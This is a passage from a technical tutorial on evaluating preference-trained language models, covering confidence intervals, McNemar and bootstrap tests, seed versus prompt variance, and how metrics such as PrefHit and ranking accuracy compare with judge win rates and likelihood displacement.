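The 276 questions are a sample from all the questions the evaluator could have used. With another 276, the same model would get a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For a hit rate $p$ on N independent prompts, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

SeAdpra's PrefHit of 0.366 has a standard error of 0.029. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.42, far above the chance level of 0.20. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many questions.

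The standard error of recall is the standard deviation of the per-prompt recall values divided by $\sqrt{N}$. In a small pool these values vary little, so a recall score can be close to chance and still be clearly different from it. If the pools have five candidates, RRHF's recall@4 of 0.8234 means that the least similar candidate was also the worst on 81 of 276 questions, compared with about 55 expected by chance. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even though RRHF failed to put the worst candidate last on the other 195 questions.

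If Slic's score of 0.6171 is recall@3, it is only 1.4 standard errors above chance. The lowest scores in that group, about 0.56, would be more than three standard errors below chance, which is another reason to be careful with the table.

Sampling error can also account for a result that seems to need explaining. In experiments by Haldar and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B had an average ρ of −0.043 before preference training. When five candidates are ordered at random, ρ has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its average over 369 prompts has a standard error of 0.026. The observed value is only 1.7 standard errors below zero and may be due to chance. After training with the reverse-KL version of f-RPO, the same model reached 0.154, almost six standard errors above zero.

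These formulas treat each prompt as one independent observation. If the evaluator samples five answers to each of 276 questions, there are 1,380 hits and misses but still only 276 independent observations. Plugging 1,380 into the formula would give SeAdpra a standard error of 0.013, which is too small. The safe procedure is to average the five results for each question, then compute the standard error over the 276 averages.

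### Comparing two models on the same prompts

PRO, the ranking method that Yang and colleagues took as a main rival, had a PrefHit of 0.303. That is about 84 questions, though no whole number out of 276 gives exactly 0.303. SeAdpra's lead is 0.063. If the two models had answered separate, independent sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.366 \times 0.634}{276}+\frac{0.303 \times 0.697}{276}} \approx 0.040.$$

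The lead is then about 1.6 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from −0.02 to 0.14. On this calculation, the two models could be equally good.

Both models answered the same questions, and some questions are easier than others for almost any model. Both will probably match the best candidate in a pool if it gives the obvious solution and miss it if it is unusual. These shared hits and misses don't affect the gap between the models, so a paired test uses only the questions on which they differ.

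Let $b$ be the number of questions on which only SeAdpra gets a hit, and $c$ the number on which only PRO does. The gap is $(b-c)/N$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}\,}.$$

McNemar's test measures how surprising the split between $b$ and $c$ would be if neither model were better. In that case, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in $b+c$ tosses, and researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

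With 101 hits for one model and 84 for the other, $b-c$ is always 17, but the p-value depends heavily on how many hits they share:

| Both hit | Only SeAdpra | Only PRO | Standard error of the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 70 | 53 | 0.040 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 51 | 34 | 0.033 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 37 | 20 | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| 75 | 26 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The first row shows what we would expect if the two models' hits were unrelated, and its standard error matches the unpaired one. The other rows show possible outcomes, not results from the paper. We therefore can't tell from the published scores alone whether the evidence is weak or strong.

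SeAdpra's lead over RRHF is probably not statistically significant. The gap is 10 questions, and McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if the two models disagreed on 20 questions or fewer. Such close agreement would be surprising for two models that were trained with different methods and each missed well over half of the questions.

McNemar's test works for hits and top-1 accuracy, which are 0 or 1 on each prompt. For recall, ρ and τ, which can take other values, a paired bootstrap is simpler. The evaluator draws N prompts at random from the test set, with replacement, and computes the gap between the two models' scores on those prompts. After repeating this about 10,000 times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the gaps as the interval. Drawing separate prompts for each model would lose the pairing and usually widen the interval.

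An evaluator can plan the size of a test set in the same way. Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which two models disagree, and $\delta$ the true gap in hit rate. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the evaluator needs about

$$N \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

prompts. If the models disagree on 20% of prompts, a gap of 10 points takes about 160 prompts, 5 points about 630, and 2 points about 3,900. A test set of 276 questions can reliably detect a gap of about 7.5 points, which is more than most rival training methods differ by.

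Comparing many models makes false alarms likely. Yang and colleagues tested seven trained models, which form 21 pairs. If all seven were equally good, about one pair would still have a p-value below 0.05 on average. Choosing among variants on the test set causes a related problem. Haldar and colleagues tried six versions of f-RPO on Qwen2.5-0.5B and selected the two with the best ranking results for their main experiments. The untrained model's top-1 accuracy in that comparison, 23.85%, is 88 out of 369, so they almost certainly used the 369 test prompts to make the selection. Some of the selected versions' advantage on those prompts may therefore be luck. They could have used the 235 validation prompts instead.

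### Variation between training runs

Many papers report a standard error that measures variation between training runs but not variation due to the choice of prompts. A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Haldar and colleagues trained each model with five seeds and reported standard errors of the mean from 0.07 to 0.59 percentage points for top-1 accuracy. With 369 prompts, however, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 2.3 points for a top-1 accuracy of 28%.

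The difference between seed error and prompt error matters when comparing methods. On Qwen2.5-7B, PL-DPO, the ranking version of DPO, had a top-1 accuracy of 30.46% with a seed error of 0.14 points. The total-variation version of f-RPO had 28.40% with a seed error of 0.10. The gap of 2.06 points is about 12 times the combined seed error of 0.17, but only 0.6 times the unpaired prompt error of 3.4.

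Both calculations are right, but they measure different kinds of variation. The seed error shows how much the result would change if the researchers retrained the models and tested them on the same 369 prompts. The prompt error shows how much it would change if they tested the same models on new prompts. Someone choosing a training method wants it to work on new prompts, so they can't leave out the prompt error.

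Running more seeds doesn't remove the element of chance in which prompts the test set contains. A standard error of 0.14 over five seeds means the runs' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, or roughly one prompt out of 369. The runs probably got nearly all the same prompts right. If the test set happens to contain a few extra prompts that suit PL-DPO, they help it in all five runs.

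A paired test would reduce the prompt error here too, probably by a lot, because both methods started from the same model. But the gap is only about eight prompts. For a single pair of runs with that gap, McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.05 only if the two models' results differed on 12 or fewer prompts.

An evaluator can account for both kinds of variation by averaging each prompt's result over the seeds and then running a paired bootstrap over the prompts. When the seed error is as small as in these experiments, adding it separately makes almost no difference. With only one training run per method, the evaluator can't estimate the seed error, so a significant result applies only to the two models tested, not to the methods that produced them.

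### Baselines stronger than random selection

A policy can score far above chance without learning much about quality, because simple rules that ignore an answer's content can also beat chance. In Haldar and colleagues' candidate pools, for example, a rule that always picks the answer from Qwen2.5-14B, the strongest generator, would be right on 31.76% of the 3,854 complete prompts, which is higher than the top-1 accuracy of any policy in the paper's tables.

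A fixed order of the generators does surprisingly well on Spearman's ρ too. If the rule always ranks the generators by their average rank over all prompts, its expected ρ for five candidates is

$$\rho = \frac{S-45}{10}, \qquad S = 1(2.31)+2(2.55)+3(2.68)+4(2.82)+5(4.64) = 49.93.$$

Each term multiplies a generator's fixed position by its average rank in the reference rankings. The result is 0.49, slightly above the best trained policy's score in the tables.

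| Rule or policy | Top-1 accuracy | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.0% | 0 |
| Weakest generator last, the rest at random | 24.6% | 0.41 |
| Highest score of any trained policy | 30.5% | 0.486 |
| Fixed order of generators | 31.8% | 0.493 |

The figures for the two rules based on generators come from all complete prompts, while those for the policies come from the 369 test prompts that remained after filtering for clear gaps in reward. The rules might do better or worse on the filtered prompts. The differences between the last two rows are also well within sampling error, so they don't show that the fixed order beats the policies. But the trained policies haven't clearly beaten the fixed order either, even though it uses none of the answers' text.

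The comparison is unfair to the policies in one way, because they aren't given the name of the model that wrote each candidate. They may still respond to it indirectly, since models differ in style, length and how predictable their text is. The researchers could settle the matter with a paired test of the fixed order against each policy on the same 369 prompts. If a policy doesn't beat the fixed order, its score provides little evidence that it can identify the better answer on a particular prompt.

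Forum pools have no fixed set of generators, but an evaluator can use other simple rules, such as always picking the longest candidate, the oldest one, or the one most similar to the question.

For PrefHit, an evaluator can also shuffle the generated answers, so that each is paired with the candidates for a different question, and compute the score as usual. Repeating this many times gives the score a policy gets without addressing the question. If long texts match more often and the best candidates tend to be long, the shuffled score might be 0.28 instead of 0.20, and a policy that scores 0.30 would be only 0.02 above that.

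### What to report

A hit rate or recall is interpretable only alongside the pool size M, the cut-off $k$, the number of prompts N, the chance level and a confidence interval. These fit on one line, which for SeAdpra would be "PrefHit@1 = 0.366 (95% interval 0.31–0.42), 276 questions, M = 5, chance 0.20", assuming the pools have five candidates. If the pools vary in size, the report should give the number of prompts at each size. If a simple rule beats random selection, its score should appear next to the chance level.

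A report comparing two models should give an interval for the difference between their scores, because two separate intervals can overlap even when a paired test finds a clear difference. It should also state whether the interval covers variation between prompts, between training runs, or both. Ideally, researchers would publish each model's result on every prompt. For the SeAdpra test set, that is a list of 276 zeros and ones per model, from which any reader can count $b$ and $c$ and run McNemar's test.

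## Testing a cheap metric against win rates

A confidence interval shows how far a PrefHit score might move with other prompts, but not whether people prefer the answers of the model with the higher score. To find that out, an evaluator has to compute both PrefHit and the win rate for a set of models and see how well the two agree. This test needs many judgements, so it is only worth doing if the evaluator then uses PrefHit many times without collecting more judgements.

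### How to run the test

The most important choice is which models to include, and it depends on what the metric is for. A metric for comparing training methods on one base model needs to be tested on versions of that model trained in different ways, while a metric for ranking models from different developers needs to be tested on several families, sizes and writing styles. Both sets should include some models of similar quality, because almost any metric can separate a very weak model from a very strong one.

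The number of models limits how much the test can show. Suppose the correlation between the metric and the win rate comes out at 0.8. The approximate 95% intervals are:

| Models in the test | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.03 to 0.98 |
| 16 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

These intervals assume that the models are independent, so ten checkpoints from one training run provide much less evidence than ten separate models. Adding prompts makes each model's scores more precise but doesn't make up for having too few models.

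Both measures should use the same prompts, and PrefHit should be computed on the same generated answers as the win rate. Otherwise a model might have a high PrefHit and a low win rate only because one set of prompts suited it better. Every model should also be compared with the same opponent, or with all the others. Each pair of answers should be judged in both orders, with a stated rule for ties.

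The evaluator can then correlate the two measures across models. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and Spearman's uses only their ranks. Reporting both, with a scatter plot, is useful because one unusual model can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself.

A count of reversed pairs is easier to interpret than a correlation. A pair of models is reversed if one has the higher metric and the other has the higher win rate. The share of reversed pairs is how often choosing between two of these models by the metric would mean picking the one with the lower win rate. Some reversals hardly matter, such as one between win rates of 51% and 50%, so the evaluator should also count reversals separately for pairs whose win rates clearly differ.

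The two measures should also agree on individual prompts. To check this, the evaluator takes the prompts on which only one of two models gets a hit and counts how often the judge prefers that model's answer. If the judge prefers the answer with the hit on 33 of 57 such prompts, the agreement is 58%. The standard error is 6.6 points, so the difference from 50% could easily be luck.

A metric can agree only weakly with the judge on single prompts and still rank models well. If it favours the better of two models on 55% of 1,000 prompts where their results differ, that model gets 100 more hits, a lead of about three standard errors. But such a metric is too unreliable to identify the particular prompts on which a model did badly. If the metric agrees with win rates across models but not at all with the judge across prompts, the metric and the win rates may both depend on something else, such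 as model size.

Finally, the evaluator should hold out a model family. Most of these metrics involve choices, such as the encoder, the value of $k$, or whether to sum or average log-probabilities. An evaluator who tries ten versions and keeps the one that best matches the win rates will overestimate how well it works. A fairer test is to choose the version using some families and then measure its agreement with the win rates on another. Repeating this with each family held out in turn shows how badly the metric might do on a new one.

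It also helps to check how well a trivial measure, such as the average length of a model's answers, predicts the win rate. If length alone correlates at 0.85 with the judge's verdicts, a metric that correlates at 0.8 may add nothing.

### Why checkpoints of one model are not enough

The easiest models to collect are checkpoints from a single training run, or several versions of one model trained with different settings. Agreement across them can be perfect even when the metric fails between models. In this invented example, A and B are models from different families:

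| Model | Hit rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, early | 0.25 | 40% |
| A, middle | 0.30 | 45% |
| A, late | 0.35 | 50% |
| B, early | 0.15 | 55% |
| B, middle | 0.20 | 60% |
| B, late | 0.25 | 65% |

Within each family the correlation is exactly 1. Across all six models it is −0.38, because every version of B has a higher win rate than every version of A, but none has a higher hit rate. This could happen if B writes in a style that the encoder places far from the reference answers. Such a style would lower the hit rates of all versions of B about equally, so comparing them with each other wouldn't reveal the problem.

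Yang and colleagues' main results may contain a real case. For 16 models, they report both PrefHit and the average score a reward model gave the answers. A reward score isn't a win rate, but it allows the same kind of check. The table below leaves out tied pairs.

| Models | Spearman correlation, PrefHit and reward | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B and its seven trained versions | 0.81 | 4 of 27 |
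| Eight general models | 0.36 | 10 of 28 |
| All 16 | 0.49 | 37 of 117 |

PrefHit matches the reward model's rankings much better among the versions of Llama2-7B than among models from different developers. With eight models in each group, the difference could be chance, but we would expect a difference in this direction. Across all 16 models, PrefHit and the reward model order about a third of pairs differently. Pythia-2.8B has the largest mismatch among the general models, with the second-highest PrefHit of all 16 but only the eleventh-highest reward.

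In the same results, PrefHit's rank correlation with reward across the 16 models is 0.49, compared with 0.20 for BLEU. The 95% interval for PrefHit's correlation runs from about 0 to 0.8, so 16 models are too few to tell which score tracks reward more closely.

### SeAdpra's agreement with reward models

Yang and colleagues compared their metrics with other scores, but not with win rates. They trained SeAdpra with different settings and correlated PrefHit and PrefRecall with scores from two reward models, BLEU and ROUGE (another measure of word overlap) across the resulting versions. They report that most Pearson correlations were above 0.8 and that the results for the two reward models were almost identical. Since every version is Llama2-7B trained with the same method, even perfect agreement would be weak evidence about other models.

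The published scores also give a more mixed picture than this description. Both reward models come from the OpenAssistant project, one with 6.9 billion parameters and one with 1.4 billion. Calculated from the paper's tables, the Pearson correlations of PrefHit@1 with each of them are:

| Setting varied (six values each) | 6.9B reward model | 1.4B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on imitating the top answer | 0.81 | 0.75 |
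| Batch size | −0.96 | 0.93 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Only two of the six correlations are above 0.8. The claim that most correlations were that high also covers PrefRecall, BLEU and ROUGE, so these six alone don't refute it. Checking the BLEU and ROUGE scores would first require a correction, because the two scores for the same training run are swapped between two tables.

The most striking results came from raising the batch size from 16 to 32. PrefHit fell from 0.351 to 0.261, and the score from the 1.4B reward model fell from 0.829 to 0.740, but the score from the 6.9B model nearly doubled, from 0.239 to 0.445. The two reward models rank the two versions in opposite order, so PrefHit can't match both.

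Even the correlation of 0.93 overstates how well the two metrics agree. The six versions form two clusters, one with batch sizes of 4 to 16 and the other with 32 to 128, and the correlation comes entirely from the gap between them. Within each cluster, the order by PrefHit is exactly the reverse of the order by the 1.4B model's score, so six of the 15 pairs are reversed and Spearman's correlation is 0.54.

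The correlations in the top row depend on a single version, the one with a weight of 0.5, which did badly on all three scores. Without it, they fall from 0.81 and 0.75 to 0.09 and −0.27. The learning-rate results are also doubtful, because two of their six rows exactly match rows in a table about a different setting. At least one of the two tables probably contains a copying error.

The way the paper interprets disagreement is also a problem. In the main text, Yang and colleagues point out that reward and PrefHit don't always rise together, and conclude that a single reward model isn't enough to judge alignment. In the appendix, they treat agreement with reward models as evidence that PrefHit works. If agreement supports PrefHit and disagreement only counts against the reward model, no result could count against PrefHit. A test against win rates needs a rule, chosen in advance, for how much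 disagreement means the metric has failed.

The best evidence for PrefHit in the paper is probably the comparison of SeAdpra with PRO on eight Stack Exchange topics. SeAdpra had higher PrefHit and higher reward on all eight. But these are eight comparisons of the same two methods, and the size of the PrefHit gain doesn't predict the size of the reward gain. Cooking had the largest gain in PrefHit, 3.2 points, and the smallest gain in reward, 0.06 points.

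The paper reports a negative correlation between SaferHit and toxicity. Across the three models, the correlation is −0.99 at an output length of 32 but +0.41 at 64. It is positive at 64 because the SFT model had by far the highest toxicity but a slightly higher SaferHit than PRO. That SaferHit lead is about 23 of the 2,848 test prompts, well within sampling error.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate during DPO training

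Chen and colleagues compared ranking accuracy directly with win rate. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO for one epoch (one pass through the training data) and measured both scores at several checkpoints. For the win rate, the model answered prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 judged 500 of the responses using AlpacaEval's instructions. They then plotted both scores against how far the model's weights had moved from those of the reference model.

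Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, as the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out data was still falling too, so a developer watching only the loss and the ranking accuracy would not have noticed that the answers were getting worse.

A further experiment varied how strongly the reference model influences training. As before, let $m$ be the policy's lead for the chosen answer and $c$ the reference model's lead for the rejected one, both in log-likelihood. The researchers multiplied $c$ by a constant $\gamma$:

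$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m+\gamma c)\big).$$

Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma = 0$ removes the reference model from the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 10$, the policy corrects a wrong order when the loss falls to 0.69 for $\gamma = 0$, 0.31 for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.13 for $\gamma = 2$. A larger $\gamma$ therefore makes a wrong order harder to correct, because training must first reduce the loss further.

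Chen and colleagues trained models with nine values of $\gamma$, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and compared the best model for each. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together among models whose weights had stayed close to the reference model, and the two measures were more closely correlated when $\gamma$ was larger.

The researchers describe the early agreement as a high correlation, but the main text gives only plots and no coefficient. A win rate from 500 responses has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so small changes between checkpoints could be noise. The experiment shows that the relationship can reverse, but it used only one small model from 2023, and where the reversal happens will probably differ for other models and datasets.

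This makes the choice of checkpoints even more important, because ranking accuracy would look like an excellent substitute for win rates if the test used only early checkpoints, and misleading if it used only late ones. The models in the test should therefore have moved at least as far from their reference models as the ones the evaluator plans to score later. The evaluator can check this for every new policy by computing its distance in weights from its reference model, which is easy when both models are available.

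### Four training methods, scored both ways

Haldar and colleagues report ranking metrics and win rates for four methods of training Qwen2.5-1.5B: PL-DPO, Mallows-RCPO (from Tang and Feng), and two versions of f-RPO. The ranking metrics again come from the 369 test prompts. For the win rate, each trained model answered AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and GPT-4.1 mini compared its answers with those of the untrained base model.

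| Method | Top-1 accuracy | Spearman's ρ with the reference ranking | Win rate over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 27.3% | 0.154 | 70.1% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 26.7% | 0.129 | 81.2% |
| PL-DPO | 24.7% | 0.047 | 56.5% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 24.1% | 0.039 | 58.8% |

Top-1 accuracy and ρ put the four methods in the same order. Like the win rate, both place the two versions of f-RPO above the other two methods, but they reverse the win-rate order within each pair. Top-1 accuracy has a Pearson correlation of 0.82 and a Spearman correlation of 0.6 with the win rate. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a random order would also place the best two methods on top one time in six.

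The win rates of PL-DPO and Mallows-RCPO differ by 2.3 points, less than one standard error if we treat the two sets of judgements as independent. We therefore don't know which method is better, so the reversal between them doesn't count as a failure of the metric.

The reversal within f-RPO is more serious. The total-variation version's win rate is 11 points higher, about five standard errors, so the difference is almost certainly real for these two models and this judge. The reverse-KL version leads in top-1 accuracy by 0.6 points, or about two prompts out of 369. A developer who chose between them by top-1 accuracy would have picked the version with the lower win rate.

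The comparison is also limited because the two measures use different prompts, which may explain some of the disagreement. The base model is an unusual opponent too, since it had no instruction training. When asked which breed of dog is smallest, it replied with an unrelated question about a former soldier. The model trained with PL-DPO repeated the prompt, then repeated one non-English token until it reached the length limit. Win rates depend heavily on how often such failures occur, but the ranking metrics score only fixed candidates, so these failures can't affect them.

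The paper also gives win rates for three other base models:

| Method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 69.1% | 88.3% | 51.2% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 65.8% | 94.8% | 55.3% |
| PL-DPO | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |
| Mallows-RCPO | 61.7% | 83.2% | 50.8% |

Combining these columns into one correlation would be a mistake because each model is compared with its own base model. The smaller Llama's win rate is 94.8% and the larger one's is 55.3%, probably because the smaller one's base model was much easier to beat, so the gap isn't evidence that the smaller Llama writes better answers. Comparing models of different sizes would require testing them all against the same opponent.

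PL-DPO has the lowest win rate on all four base models. On a fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, it has the highest top-1 accuracy of the four methods, but the paper gives no win rates for that model. If PL-DPO also had the lowest win rate there, top-1 accuracy would have ranked the worst method first. Running AlpacaEval on the four trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B would show whether it did, and would take few resources.

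### Errors in the win rate

When the judge is a model, the win rate is only an estimate of what people prefer. This section has so far treated it as correct, but some of its disagreements with a substitute metric may be the judge's mistakes.

*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li et al., 2025) describes a preference between two answers as the share of a population that would choose each one. Most model judges give a single verdict, which discards the size of the majority. Suppose 60% of people prefer A's answer to B's on every prompt. A judge that always sides with the majority would give A a 100% win rate, while asking one random person per prompt would give about 60%. Both measures are reasonable, but an evaluator needs to know which one the metric should predict.

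Li and colleagues trained judges to state the probability that people would prefer one answer over another. Their version of Gemma-2-9B agreed with human annotations 73.17% of the time on PandaLM, a dataset of compared answers, and did better than every other judge they tested, including GPT-4. Some of the remaining 27% may be comparisons on which people disagree among themselves.

The same judge agreed with the majority label 87% of the time on another set of 1,000 prompts, up from 78% when the researchers asked the untrained model for its confidence. But Gemini 2.5 Flash produced these labels by playing a variety of personas, so the 87% measures agreement with another model, and high agreement is only useful here if the labels came from people.

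The effect of a judge's errors depends on whether they are random. If the judge is right on 73% of prompts and its errors are equally likely in both directions, a true win rate of 60% becomes

$$0.73 \times 0.60 + 0.27 \times 0.40 \approx 0.55.$$

All the win rates move towards 50%, but with enough prompts the models stay in the right order. The main drawback is that the test needs more prompts to detect the same difference.

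Sampling adds more noise, because a model can write many different responses to the same prompt. Huo and colleagues criticise the usual benchmarks for judging only one of them. Sampling several responses per prompt reduces this noise but multiplies the number of judgements.

The evaluator can estimate how much random noise lowers the correlation. They divide the prompts into two random halves, compute every model's win rate on each half, and correlate the two sets of win rates across models. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability of the win rate on the full set of prompts is approximately

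$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

The same calculation gives the reliability of the substitute metric. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the highest correlation we can expect between the measures is about $\sqrt{R_{\text{win}} R_{\text{metric}}}$. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, this limit is about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.7 would be close to that limit, but it would be less impressive if both reliabilities were 0.98.

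This calculation doesn't detect a bias that affects both halves equally, such as a preference for long answers. Suppose people prefer model X's answers to a common opponent's on 55% of prompts, and model Y's on 50%. X's answers are always shorter than the opponent's and Y's are always longer. The judge picks the wrong answer 20% of the time when people prefer the shorter one, and 5% of the time when they prefer the longer one.

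| Model | Win rate with people | Win rate with the judge | Judge agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (short answers) | 55% | 46% | 87% |
| Y (long answers) | 50% | 58% | 88% |

The judge is right on nearly nine prompts out of ten for both models but ranks them in the wrong order. A substitute metric that correctly ranked X above Y would therefore count as reversing the pair. Conversely, a metric that also favored long answers would agree with the judge for the wrong reason.

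Only people can tell these cases apart, but they need to judge only a sample. The evaluator can show them randomly chosen answers from the reversed pairs, to find out whether the metric or the judge was wrong, and from pairs on which the metric and judge agree, to look for biases shared by both. At the earlier estimate of $1 per human comparison, 200 comparisons from each group would cost $400.

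## How scores and answer quality come apart

Even with unlimited prompts and a perfect judge, a substitute metric could disagree with the win rate. Ranking accuracy tests a policy on fixed candidates, which may be nothing like the answers the policy writes. PrefHit scores the policy's own answers, but only by their similarity to other answers. A policy can therefore do well on either metric and still write answers people dislike.

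### Which evaluations follow from preference data

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask how to evaluate a policy from preference data alone. Their setup has a distribution of prompts $p(x)$, a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, an opponent $\mu(y' \mid x)$, and the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$. An evaluation $\phi$ turns these into one number, and they require it to have two properties.

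Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt $x$, the policy always gives $y$ and the opponent always gives $y'$. It requires the score to be $h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$, so an answer that more people prefer gets a higher score.

Prevalence-consistency means that each answer counts in proportion to how often the policy gives it. If a policy acts like $\pi_1$ with probability $a$ and like $\pi_2$ otherwise, its score must be

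$$\phi\big(a\pi_1 + (1-a)\pi_2\big) = a\,\phi(\pi_1) + (1-a)\,\phi(\pi_2).$$

The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation has both properties if and only if

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The proof of this formula starts with the case where the prompt and both answers are certain, because preference-consistency fixes the score there. A policy that gives one answer 30% of the time and another 70% of the time is a mixture of two such cases, so its score must be 0.3 times the first case's score plus 0.7 times the second's. Applying the same step to the opponent's answers and then to the prompts gives the full average. Conversely, any average of this form has both properties.

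If $h$ leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ converts them to log-odds and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, it is the difference between the two models' average rewards. The theorem therefore allows many evaluations, which can disagree. Suppose that on every prompt, 70% of people prefer policy A's answer to the opponent's, while 90% prefer policy B's answer to the opponent's on half the prompts and 45% do on the rest. A has a higher win rate than B (70% versus 67.5%) but lower average log-odds (0.85 versus 1.00).

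Ranking accuracy isn't prevalence-consistent, because it counts a pair the same whether the policy writes those two answers often or never. PrefHit weights answers by how often the policy writes them, but it isn't preference-consistent, because its score depends on which candidate is nearest rather than on how many people prefer the answer.

The theorem doesn't fully support the paper's subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate". The result depends largely on requiring the score to be an average. A developer may reasonably care most about the worst answer in a thousand, but prevalence-consistency rules out that goal. The theorem also takes the judge's preferences as given, so it can't show whether a model judge agrees with people.

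A metric without these properties can still be useful. The square of the win rate isn't prevalence-consistent, but it ranks all policies in the same order as the win rate. Ranking accuracy or PrefHit may still correlate with win rates among the policies developers actually train, but only testing can show whether they do. Zhang and Ranganath cite earlier experiments in which ranking accuracy and win rate correlated little.

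### A perfect ranking with a 3% win rate

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, ranked from best to worst as a, b, c and d. The opponent always gives c, and the candidate pool contains only a and b.

| | a | b | c | d | Ranks the pool correctly | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.97 | Yes | 3% |
| Policy Q | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | No | 95% |

P gives a twice the probability of b, so its ranking accuracy is 1. But it outputs d 97% of the time and loses to the opponent whenever it does. Q gives b a higher probability than a, so its ranking accuracy is 0, but both answers beat the opponent. Q's win rate is 0.30 + 0.60 + 0.10/2 = 0.95, counting a tie as half a win.

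PrefHit could be wrong in the same way, because which policy scores higher would depend on the wording of d, the worst answer. If d is worded like a, P's PrefHit@1 is 0.99, while Q's is 0.30 or 0.40, depending on which candidate is nearer to c. If d is worded like b, P's score falls to 0.02.

Adding c and d to the pool would reveal P's weakness, but it wouldn't make ranking accuracy equivalent to the win rate. A policy that gives the four answers probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23 ranks them all correctly and wins 65% of the time, while Q ranks one of the six pairs incorrectly and wins 95% of the time.

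Real candidate pools cover even less of a policy's output than the 3% in P's case. In the earlier five-candidate example, the most likely candidate had a log-likelihood of −52, so the policy would write exactly that text less than once in 10²² attempts. Ranking accuracy is useful only if the candidates' likelihoods help predict the quality of the very different texts the policy does produce.

Drawing the candidates from the policy itself would help, but the choice of score still matters. Zhang and Ranganath compare two policies on a prompt with three answers, using the DPO loss and the true preference probabilities. One policy gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.8, 0.001 and 0.199. The first policy has the lower (better) loss but also the lower win rate, even though the loss is averaged over answers drawn from each policy.

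The paper reports losses of 0.51 and 0.78 and win rates of 0.54 and 0.67, but its stated probabilities give losses of 0.69 and 0.86 (with β = 1) and win rates of 0.51 and 0.78. The conclusion holds with either set, because the policy with the higher loss also has the higher win rate. Its loss is high because it cut the middle answer's probability to 1/500 of its starting value, which barely affects the win rate. Ranking accuracy over all three pairs is higher for the policy with the better answers, at 2/3 versus 1/3, so it would have led to the right choice here.

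### Likelihood displacement

Preference training can push a policy toward P, even though P may look contrived. DPO widens the gap between the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected answers, and can do so while lowering both. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answers' average log-likelihood during successful training.

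Suppose Q is the reference model and training on the pair (a, b) turns it into P. The margin in favour of a rises from −0.69 to +0.69, and with β = 0.1 the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.626. Ranking accuracy rises from 0 to 1, but the win rate drops from 95% to 3%. The only other sign of this decline is the probability of a, which falls from 0.30 to 0.02.

Razin and colleagues produced this effect by training small and medium-sized models to agree or disagree with a statement, using a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a run with those values, "Never" starts at no more than 0.15 and its probability relative to "No" falls further, so ranking accuracy stays at 1 throughout.

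They explain this through the vectors a language model uses to score each possible next word. A word's score is the product of its vector with the model's internal state, and training on a pair moves that state along the difference between the two words' vectors. In an invented example with two dimensions, let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). One step in that direction changes the scores as follows:

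| Word | Calculation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 | −1 |
| Never | 3 × (−1) + 0 × 1 | −3 |
| Yes | (−2) × (−1) + 1 × 1 | +3 |

"No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. "Never" is more negative than "No", so moving the model away from it also moves the model away from negative answers in general.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal states over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. Then

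$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2 .$$

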